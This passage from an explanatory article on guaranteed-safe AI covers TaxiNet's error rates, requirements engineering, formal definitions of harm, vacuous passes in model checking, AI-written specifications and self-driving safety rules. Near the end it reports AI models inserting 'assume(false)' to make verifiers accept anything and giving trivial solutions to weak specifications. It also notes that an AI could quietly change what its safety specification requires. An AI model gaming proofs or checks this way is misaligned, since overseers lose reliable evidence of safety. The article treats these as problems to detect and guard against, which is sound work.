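Most of the first figure comes from a single error, in which TaxiNet correctly places the aircraft on the line but wrongly estimates that it is pointing left, so the controller steers right to compensate. This has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, and other misreadings add 0.010.

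Leaving on the left is far less likely and adds less than 0.01 percentage points, so the total without the check is about 0.9 per cent. TaxiNet recognises an aircraft pointing left 96 per cent of the time but one pointing right only 52 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. A developer can use such differences in the table to decide which training images to collect.

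The image check is a set of rules about neuron values inside the network. The team extracted the rules from a separate set of images by looking for patterns that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on the rest rose to 66 per cent for position and 76 per cent for heading, and the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves fell to about 0.4 per cent.

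Even 0.4 per cent would be alarming for a real aircraft. But the model is coarse, and Păsăreanu and colleagues still planned to use finer bands and validate the model with hardware simulations, so the figures are better evidence for the method than about Boeing's system.

### What the figures assume

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite number of images. For example, TaxiNet placed the aircraft on the centre line in 151 of the 629 images from the far right, which gives a probability of 0.240 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.207 to 0.273. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the uncertainty in all the entries into confidence intervals for the safety of the whole system, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent. The intervals were narrower with the image check than without it.

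These intervals are much harder to compute than the probabilities. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of about thirty steps, whereas FACT could not compute intervals for more than three moves in two hours. Even for runs that short, the team had to leave out every type of error that did not occur in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified an aircraft pointing left as pointing right, but finding no such errors in 2,101 images is still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.14 per cent. In the one case small enough to compare, including such errors made very little difference.

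A confidence interval also covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images, and a change in lighting can easily break this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error counts for TaxiNet in bright and dark images. If the rows of its tables are the true states, as is usual, then for an aircraft on the line and heading straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right 964 times in bright images and reported the aircraft as angled to one particular side 44 times. In dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. A probability calculated from the bright images would therefore be wrong at dusk, and collecting more bright images would narrow the interval without correcting the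 error.

The model also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, since it draws a new one each time. But glare from a low sun can last for the whole run and cause the same mistake repeatedly. In the worst case, with every entry in the table unchanged, the chance of all three mistakes in succession would equal the smallest of their three probabilities, 0.172, which is about nineteen times the calculated 0.0091.

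The same assumption makes the system look less likely to abort than it is. If each image fails the check independently with probability 0.179, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In fog, though, if one image failed, the next nine probably would too. As a third simplification, the model treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise.

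### Facts, machine and requirement

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must achieve, has a general scheme for arguments like this one. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it in the 1990s. Zave sums up its main lesson as being that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the scheme as:

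E, S ⊢ R

E is a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. S describes the machine's behavior at its interface with the environment, and R is what the customer wants. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the environment.

One of Jackson's examples is a lift that must stop at a floor. As the car rises, a sensor switches on when it is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Those facts belong to E. S requires the software to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. If it does, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets the car travel 12 inches instead, the software still does what S requires and the reasoning is still valid, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor because E is false.

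In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model corresponds to E and the safety specification to R, whereas Jackson uses "specification" for S. In the TaxiNet analysis, R is a limit on the probability of leaving the taxiway, and S is the controller's steering rule. The network is part of the machine, but nobody can write down what it does in a form that a proof could use. Its measured error rates are therefore included in E, along with the rules of movement, as assumptions of the proof.

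The terms in E and R also need clear meanings. For each basic term, Jackson asks for a designation, an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. An everyday word like "flight" can make a poor basic term, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two flights combined on one plane are still two. Păsăreanu and colleagues define TaxiNet's first variable as the distance of the plane from the centre line. This definition doesn't specify which point on the plane to measure from, and a wheel could be off the pavement while the nose was 7 metres from the line. No designation is perfect, and Jackson points out that a claim about the real system can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

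### A valid proof about the wrong thing

Jackson gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of a missing designation. A control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The panel was supposed to show "shut" exactly when the valve was shut, but the indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. An engineer could have proved that the indicator always matched the current, but to conclude anything about the valve, the engineer would also have had to assume that it always moved when the current changed. Jackson lists the faulty indicator as one contributory cause of the accident.

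A repainting crew could cause a similar failure on a taxiway. The TaxiNet specification treats "within 8 metres of the centre line" as equivalent to "on the taxiway", which is true only if the line runs down the middle. If the crew painted the new line 3 metres too far to the right, an aircraft 6 metres to the right of it would satisfy the specification but be 9 metres from the middle and off the pavement. Testing TaxiNet's estimates against the actual distance to the new line would not reveal the problem, because those estimates may be perfect. The proof would still be valid, but the distance it uses would no longer determine whether the aircraft is on the taxiway.

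### Harm, which no sensor reports

Many proposed safety specifications refer to harm, which no instrument can measure the way a surveyor can measure where the pavement ends. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in an appendix, using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable's value from the variables that influence it. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set one variable to a different value and recompute everything that depends on it.

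The definition adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event X = x causes harm if there are an alternative x′ and outcomes o and o′ such that:

- the actual outcome o has a lower utility than the default, and
- X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, where o′ has a higher utility than o.

In the simple version, the second condition means that if X had been x′, the outcome would have been o′. (The appendix's numerical illustration of causation swaps the two values of its variable Y, but the general wording is correct.)

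Suppose an aircraft drifts towards the edge of a taxiway while a flight attendant is standing in the cabin. The controller brakes hard, and the attendant falls and sprains a wrist. A model that can decide whether the braking harmed the attendant needs at least the following:

| Part of the model | In this example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions | D: the aircraft is drifting; A: the attendant is standing | Sensors |
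| Action X | Hard braking, gentle braking or none | The controller's log |
| Outcome O | Unhurt, sprained wrist or badly injured | A medical report |
| Utility of each outcome | 1, 0.7 and 0.2 | Somebody's judgement |
| Default utility | 1 | Somebody's judgement |

It also needs an equation for O. Suppose the attendant is badly injured if the aircraft is drifting and the controller doesn't brake, sprains a wrist if standing during hard braking, and is unhurt otherwise.

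The actual outcome has utility 0.7, below the default of 1. With gentle braking, the attendant would have been unhurt. Hard braking therefore caused harm.

This verdict is easy to reverse without changing the fall or any sensor reading. If the engineers leave gentle braking out of the model, perhaps because they think the surface is too slippery for it to work, the only alternative is not braking at all, which leads to a utility of 0.2, so hard braking caused no harm. If they keep gentle braking but lower the default to 0.6, because people in an emergency can't expect to escape every minor injury, hard braking again caused no harm.

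*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) develops this kind of definition in more detail. It takes the utilities and a context-dependent default as given, and leaves open whose utility to use. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that the definition counts some actions as harms when we would not want to. For example, suppose a medic treats the attendant's wrist and raises the utility from 0.7 to 0.8, when a better treatment would have raised it to 0.9. If the default is still 1, the treatment meets both conditions for harm. We can avoid this by setting the default for an injured patient at 0.7, but then somebody has to choose a suitable default for every situation.

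The simple test for causation also fails if the pilot and the controller brake hard at the same moment and either action alone would have made the attendant fall. The test would then imply that neither of them caused the fall. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated, and they present their definition of harm only as a starting point.

### Proxy, learned predicate or written definition

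One way to tie a word like "harm" to the world is to replace it with something measurable. The engineers could require that deceleration never exceed 2 metres per second squared, which an accelerometer can measure and a verifier can handle easily. But as Dalrymple and colleagues note, such substitutes are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gentle deceleration normally goes with a safe cabin, but a controller optimised under this rule might learn to swerve instead of braking, and the attendant would still fall.

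A second option is to train a neural network to recognise harm from examples and use its output as a term in an otherwise logical specification. The network may recognise kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. Engineers could measure its error rates, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet, but the measurements would be less useful. People agree on how to measure a distance but often disagree about whether someone was harmed, so the correct labels are in doubt. A planner also searches for plans that pass, whereas nothing on a taxiway searches for images that TaxiNet gets wrong. If the network misses 1 per cent of harmful plans and the planner considers 1,000 of them, about ten will pass, and the planner may well rank one of those ten above every harmless plan.

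The third option is a written definition, such as the causal one. People can read it, argue about it and find cases where it goes wrong, as the objection about default utilities shows. But in Jackson's scheme, a definition introduces a term by means of other terms, which makes a description more convenient without connecting it any further to the world. Designations make that connection. So if harm is defined by outcomes, utilities and defaults, someone still has to connect those terms to the world.

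A proxy is probably the best choice for the taxiway, because keeping the wheels on the pavement is close to what the owner cares about and a surveyor can check it. None of the three options is adequate yet for harm in general, though a written definition at least shows which judgements someone has to make.

### When a better model lacks the old variables

Even a well-grounded specification can lose its meaning when the world model improves. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their model of the world, which he calls their ontology. If such an agent replaces its ontology, the original goal may not be well defined in the new one, in which case the agent can't plan towards it until the mismatch is resolved.

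Suppose the engineers replace the five-band taxiway model with one that tracks every wheel on a surveyed map of the pavement. The new model has no variable for the aircraft's distance from the centre line, so the old specification is neither true nor false in it. Before anyone can revise the certificate, someone has to map each new state to an old one.

Several translations of the rule may fit the old model. That model treated the aircraft as a single point, which could correspond to the nose wheel, the midpoint between the main wheels or the outermost wheel. The choice may hardly matter on a straight taxiway. In a tight turn, however, the nose wheel might be 7 metres from the line and the outermost wheel 10, so the aircraft would pass under one translation and fail under another. The old model gives no reason to prefer either, so the engineers have to go back to the rule's purpose, which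 was to keep the aircraft on the pavement, and choose the outermost wheel.

The purpose of a specification about harm is harder to recover. A more detailed medical model might replace the three outcomes for the attendant with thousands of possible bodily states, including a wrist that heals in a week but causes pain twenty years later. The utilities of the three old outcomes don't determine a value for that state. If the specification uses a learned predicate, the predicate's inputs may also no longer exist. de Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such changes and discusses some approaches. Until a reliable procedure exists, the translation belongs to the trusted base. An AI system that wrote its own translation could change what its safety specification requires without changing the specification's text.

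## Chip designs that passed their checks for no good reason

A specification passes vacuously when it holds for a reason unrelated to what its writers wanted to check. This can happen even when the specification refers to exactly the right things in the world. Chip designers met the problem early because they were among the first to use model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach and determine whether a formula holds throughout. If the formula fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a run of the design that breaks the formula, but if it holds, the engineers traditionally get only the answer "true".

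Suppose a chip contains an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared bus. A component raises a request, and the arbiter answers with a grant. The specification is that every request is eventually granted. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, this is:

G (request → F grant)

G means "at every moment", and F means "now or at some later moment". The engineers also need a model of the components around the arbiter, and they usually write this model by hand. Suppose it starts with the bus marked as busy, allows a request only while the bus is idle, and frees the bus only when a component that requested it has finished. No component can ever make the first request, so the formula is true, even if the arbiter is broken and can never grant a request.

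### What IBM found

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, who worked on model checking at IBM in Haifa, described such cases in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) and a longer version, *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). In their experience, about 20 per cent of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the hand-written model of the chip's surroundings).

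The 20 per cent figure summarises their practice at one company, so it may not carry over to other fields. The passes were informative because engineers write a rule about requests only if they expect the chip to receive some. If the model rules requests out, it contradicts what the engineers believe about the chip, and an ordinary "true" hides the contradiction.

### Replacing a part and checking again

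Under the IBM definition, a formula passes for no good reason, or vacuously, if it passes and has a part that does not affect whether it passes. Let φ be a formula that holds in the model M, let ψ be a part of φ, and write φ[ψ ← x] for φ with ψ replaced by x. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if φ[ψ ← x] also holds in M for every formula x.

Trying every possible x would take forever, but one well-chosen replacement is enough when the part occurs only once. For the arbiter, the procedure is:

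1. Check the original formula. If it fails, the engineers have an ordinary counterexample and can stop.
2. Choose a part, such as "F grant", and replace it with whatever makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. Here that is "false", which gives G (request → false), or "no request ever occurs".
3. Check the new formula. If it passes, any other replacement would pass too, since "false" was the hardest case. The original pass was vacuous.
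4. If the new formula fails, keep the counterexample. It is a run that contains a request. The original formula holds in every run, so in this one the arbiter grants the request.

The run from step 4 is a witness, an example of the formula holding for a real reason. Engineers can read it much as they would a counterexample, and may notice something odd even though the check passed.

The IBM method covered a restricted class of formulas and did not examine every part. In *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised it to a much richer logic and to each occurrence of each part. Some parts must be replaced with "true" instead of "false". For example, the arbiter formula is hardest to satisfy when requests are constant, so "request" is replaced with "true". This gives G F grant, meaning there is always another grant to come. The number of extra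 checks grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

This closer examination can also raise false alarms. An arbiter that offers the bus to each component in turn, whether or not it has asked, satisfies G F grant, so the original formula passes vacuously even though the arbiter works correctly. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users of model checkers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms to detect cases nobody cares about. The most useful case to look for is probably the one in the original arbiter example, where the triggering condition never occurs.

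Computing time is a weaker objection to vacuity checks for some common logics. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, treats vacuity as a sign that a passing property could be strengthened and still pass. They found that thoroughly checking formulas for vacuity in CTL, a widely used temporal logic, adds very little time to ordinary model checking.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends the idea of vacuity to specifications on their own, so engineers can look for it before they have a design. For example, they can compare a requirement that every request is granted with another that forbids requests, and see that any chip that meets both will meet the first vacuously.

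### A gauge that never sticks

In guaranteed-safe AI, a vacuous pass can come from the world model, the specification or the policy, and different tests reveal these causes.

One cause is that the model never reaches the condition that triggers a rule. Suppose the owner of the storage tank adds a rule that the software must sound an alarm within a minute of the gauge sticking. The world model includes small errors in the gauge's readings but never a stuck gauge, so the software passes even if its programmers forgot to write an alarm.

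The test is to replace "the software sounds an alarm within a minute" with "false" and verify again. The verifier then proves that the gauge never sticks. If the model were a sound overapproximation, the real gauge would never stick either. Anyone who has worked with gauges knows that they can stick, and will conclude that the model has left something out.

A probabilistic specification can require almost nothing even when its trigger does occur. Suppose the rule limits the chance that the gauge sticks without an alarm to 0.05 per ten-hour shift, and the model gives the gauge a 0.004 chance of sticking in each hour. The chance that it sticks during the shift is 1 − 0.996¹⁰ = 0.039, so software with no alarm still passes. The replacement test reveals the problem, because the rule still passes with "false" in place of the alarm. Checking whether the gauge can stick would miss it, because the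 gauge can stick. The owner could instead limit the chance of a missing alarm given that the gauge has stuck.

### Assumptions that leave no possible world

Contradictory assumptions cause a more complete failure. Suppose one engineer writes that the inflow never drops below 50 litres a minute, because the supplier guarantees it. Another writes that a cleaning cycle shuts the inlet for the last ten minutes of every hour. After fifty minutes, no inflow satisfies both statements, so the model contains no ten-hour runs. A verifier can then prove both that the tank never overflows in a ten-hour run and that it overflows in every one.

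The formal definition also allows this, because its types let the world model return an empty set of distributions. Suppose the specification uses the highest probability of overflow that the model allows. If the set is empty, the usual convention sets that value to 0, which is below the owner's limit of 0.05. A claim about every model in a set is likewise true when the set has no members.

One test is to have the verifier try to prove something absurd, such as that the tank is full and empty at the same moment. If it finds a proof, the assumptions contradict each other. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that they are consistent, because the verifier may have run out of time. A better test is to find a single run that satisfies every assumption. The run must last the full ten hours, since a half-hour run would end before the contradiction appeared. Engineers can also check whether the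 model permits the events logged during a real shift, which guards against a model that is consistent but doesn't match the real tank.

### An aircraft that never leaves its stand

A policy can also be safe because it does nothing. An aircraft standing on the centre line with its brakes on stays within 8 metres of the line indefinitely. Similarly, a vehicle that is always allowed to brake, as in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, can meet the conditions of its proof by never setting off.

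The replacement method does not detect this. Replacing "within 8 metres of the line" with "false" gives a formula that fails if the model has any run. The method therefore reports a real pass, with a run of a stationary aircraft as the witness. A person who looks at the witness will notice the problem, but a program that records only the verdict will miss it.

The simplest test is to put a deliberately idle policy into the same model and check it against the same specification. If the idle policy passes, the specification doesn't require the policy to do its task. This can be fine, because a safe stop should pass a safety check, but the owner then needs a separate requirement for the task, such as reaching the runway within ten minutes with probability at least 0.95. What counts as a lazy policy also depends on the system being controlled. A tank overflows if its pump stays off, so the lazy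 policy there is to run the pump all day, which wastes electricity.

The problem remains when a policy is compared with inaction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of ARIA's programme, gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. An idle policy adds no risk, so it always passes. If the limit applies to the added risk and the tank is certain to overflow with the pump off, every other policy also passes, because none can make an overflow more likely. Such a specification therefore needs an absolute limit as well as the relative one.

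### How good are the specifications that AI systems write?

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over more of the proving. AI systems increasingly write those too. Most of the evidence so far comes from programs, where the specification is a condition on a function's output.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty result has no elements to check. This combines two of the failures above, since the condition about elements never applies and the program passes by doing nothing.

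Lahiri describes an automated way to find such gaps. We take a test with a known correct answer, change the answer, and see whether the specification rejects the changed version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Four changed answers might give the following:

| Proposed result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
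| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification catches two of the four wrong answers, so its completeness score is 0.5. The corrected version also requires every common element to appear in the result, and it catches all four. Lahiri reports an evaluation in which automated measures of this kind found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human reviewers had missed. However, the score depends on which changes somebody tries. GPT-4's specification would have scored 1 if the table had contained only its last two rows.

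### When the reference answer is wrong

Another way to judge an AI-written specification is to compare it with one that a person wrote. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An AI system reads a description in English and writes a formal specification, then has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark, points out that this method assumes the reference is sound and complete.

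In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the CLEVER benchmark. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error lay in how the condition was written in Lean. A common slip was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element" would become a demand that every list be non-empty, which no program can meet.

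The AI-written specifications did better, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the agents judged their validity. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements only for Claude, the strongest agent. With one attempt and a minimal prompt, the agents produced valid readings of the description for 91, 85 and 75 per cent of the problems. Claude's errors were mostly missing constraints, so its faulty specifications tended to be too weak. The agents proved their specifications equivalent to the reference for only 59, 49 and 34 of the 161 problems. Claude's main obstacle was errors in the references, not difficulty finding proofs.

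Writing programs and proving them correct exposed only about half of the bad references. For most of the rest, the agents produced a program and a valid proof that it met the faulty specification. This happened more often when the error had made the specification weaker. Random testing also missed many of them. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that used it to flag 18 of the 161 entries, 16 of them because the specification was too weak.

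The equivalence check had a vacuous pass of its own. For specifications P and Q, CLEVER asks for a proof that:

for every program f, (P holds of f on every input) ↔ (Q holds of f on every input)

If P and Q each require something impossible on some input, no program satisfies either of them. Both sides of the equivalence are then false for every program f, so the equivalence is true even if P is about sorting and Q is about prime numbers. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one. The second remedy is similar to the IBM witness, but uses a program instead of a run.

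### Weak specifications in a larger benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages and asked AI models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. Language models had translated many of the specifications from other languages, so Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare each translation with its source. The comparison was meant to catch lost content, such as a condition replaced by "ensures true", which every program satisfies.

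They also inspected roughly 120 successful solutions by hand, five for each language and source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations. The share of weak specifications in the whole benchmark may be lower, because the sample contains only tasks that the AI models had solved, and weak specifications are easier to meet. When a specification was weak, the models often gave a trivial solution, which is a correct answer to the task as written. The benchmark also includes CLEVER's 161 specifications, so it presumably inherited their errors.

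A model can also create a vacuous pass inside the proof. Some verification languages allow a program to include the line "assume(false)", after which the verifier accepts anything, as it did with the contradictory assumptions about the tank's inflow. Bursuc and colleagues searched the models' answers for this and similar tricks and rejected any that used them. They also prevented the models from changing the specifications. These safeguards help keep a model from bypassing or altering a specification, but they can't fix one that is too weak.

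### Passing for a real reason

A formula can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one. Suppose the engineers repair the model of the arbiter so that requests occur, and the witness shows a component receiving its grant. The formula still allows the arbiter to grant the bus to two components at once, or to take an hour to answer, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Likewise, the taxiway rule can pass for a real reason even if a crew has painted the centre line in the wrong place.

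Sometimes two specifications are both reasonable, and testing them can't show which one the user meant. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Under one reading, the program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Under another, it drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Each reading has a precise specification that rejects wrong answers and that a program can meet.

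Even a long list of readings may not include the intended one. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for all the admissible readings of 105 CLEVER problems whose reference specifications it had not matched in an earlier run. Claude wrote 290 specifications, and only 15, covering 11 problems, were provably equivalent to the references. Many of those references were faulty, but for 13 problems in the benchmark the reference was sound and no generated specification ever matched it.

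TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri also describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. But if all the candidates are based on the same misreading of the request, they won't disagree about it, so TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

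## Modelling people and the system itself in a rule for safe driving

No single user can say which specification is right for a car on a public road. Traffic law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards what was reasonable. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, turned this duty of care into formulas that a car can check while it drives. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

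Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they expect the public to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. A company would need to drive at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, to show this, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. Even a billion hours would not be conclusive, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37 per cent chance of having none in that time.

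RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rules apply however the car plans its movements, so the planner can be a neural network. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the assumptions about road users belong to the world model, and the rules are the safety specification. A proof on paper and a run-time check of the car's commands together serve as the verifier.

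### The minimum following distance

Suppose an automated car follows another car along a single lane, and neither ever reverses. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The worst case has three parts:

1. While responding, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v_r + aρ.
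2. It then travels (v_r + aρ)²/2b before it stops.
3. The front car travels v_f²/2B before it stops.

The rear car must therefore keep a distance of at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s², the distance is 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

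When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at up to a for the time ρ, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents the rear car from hitting the front one. A collision can't happen while the gap is safe, and whenever the gap becomes too short, the proper response restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits.

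If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres and the safe distance becomes 114 metres. A car with a certificate for 102.75 metres is then 11.25 metres too close, and in the worst case it hits the stationary car ahead at about 34 km/h. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because its premise that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² is false.

A crash isn't certain, because the rear car may brake harder than the rule requires. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of the rule's logic, treats b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and does so after responding, it stops within 95 metres, with room to spare. But the guarantee can't assume this, because the rule requires only 4 m/s².

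The formula itself also has a flaw. Its proof assumes that b is smaller than B, in which case the cars are closest either at the start or when both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined cases where the rear car brakes harder. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still responding, and the gap shrinks until their speeds match after 2.5 seconds. The rear car therefore needs a starting gap of 7.5 metres to avoid a collision. The definition of a safe distance was correct, but the formula didn't always satisfy it, so Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. Their study was not independent, since Intel funded it and employed one of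 its authors, and Intel and Mobileye were already running RSS in a test fleet.

### Drivers as a set of possible actions

In the RSS model, the driver ahead may brake at any rate from zero to B at any moment. The model does not predict what the driver will do, and it contains nothing about the driver's mood, habits or reasons for braking. The pilot in the ACAS X model may likewise do anything within fixed limits.

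Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of nondeterminism for people in general. They doubt anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Instead, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person.

Choosing the size of the set is difficult. The table below uses the values from the example but varies the assumed limit on the front car's braking. The traffic figures are for cars 5 metres long that all keep the minimum distance. The impact speeds are for a front car that actually brakes at 10 m/s² and a rear car that does the least the rule requires.

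| Assumed limit on front braking | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour | Impact speed if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 69 m | 1,459 | 68 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 102.75 m | 1,002 | 34 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m | 908 | No collision |
| None (it may stop instantly) | 159 m | 659 | No collision |

If the rule assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. A limit of 5 m/s² more than doubles the flow, but an ordinary driver making an emergency stop on a dry road can brake harder than that, and the guarantee would then fail in the situation it was meant for.

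Weather makes the braking bounds harder to choose. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at no more than 1 g, 40.5 metres is enough. If the rear car might be on ice with only 0.05 g of braking and the front car might stop almost at once, the distance is 727 metres. A single set of bounds that covered icy roads would require the longer distance on dry roads too, which would be impractical.

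Their remedy is to divide the operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry level roads or icy hills, and prove safety separately within each. The car then has to decide which region it is in. This could also help with people. A ball rolling into the street is a good reason to expect a child to run out, so the car could switch to a more cautious region when it sees one. If it assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out, it would hardly move. The proofs can still avoid probabilities, but only because the uncertainty is now in the choice of region.

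### Who chooses the limits?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the safe distance in metres would be roughly half the speed in km/h, a German rule of thumb. At 30 m/s, its values give 53 metres and the rule of thumb gives 54, about half the distance in the worked example. Matching the rule of thumb makes the car fit in with local driving, but it is not evidence that a particular car can brake at 6 m/s².

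Engineers can also take limits from data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for forecasting traffic, estimates limits on braking and acceleration from road users' past movements instead of using fixed values. Estimating limits from past movements may well improve a forecast, but it is a weak basis for a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently for an hour may have had no reason to brake harder.

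The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. For common situations, such as following another car or approaching a crossing, it lists the quantities that a safety model must bound. The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. A presentation from shortly before publication (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The presentation gives the bounds as symbols, not numbers, so two manufacturers could presumably follow the standard with different limits. It also cites a German regulation that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under that assumption, the required distance in the worked example is 114 metres.

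A companion guide, IEEE 3321, followed in 2025 and covers how to choose and validate the numbers. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that an amendment with more scenarios and road users was on sale as an approved draft. The working group then had eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attended as observers. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

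### Free from blame, but not from collisions

RSS gives a weaker guarantee about traffic as a whole than about the car in front. It guarantees only that a car that obeys the rules won't cause an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a rule against ever being in this position would keep the car in the car park. Accidents would disappear altogether only if all road users followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits.

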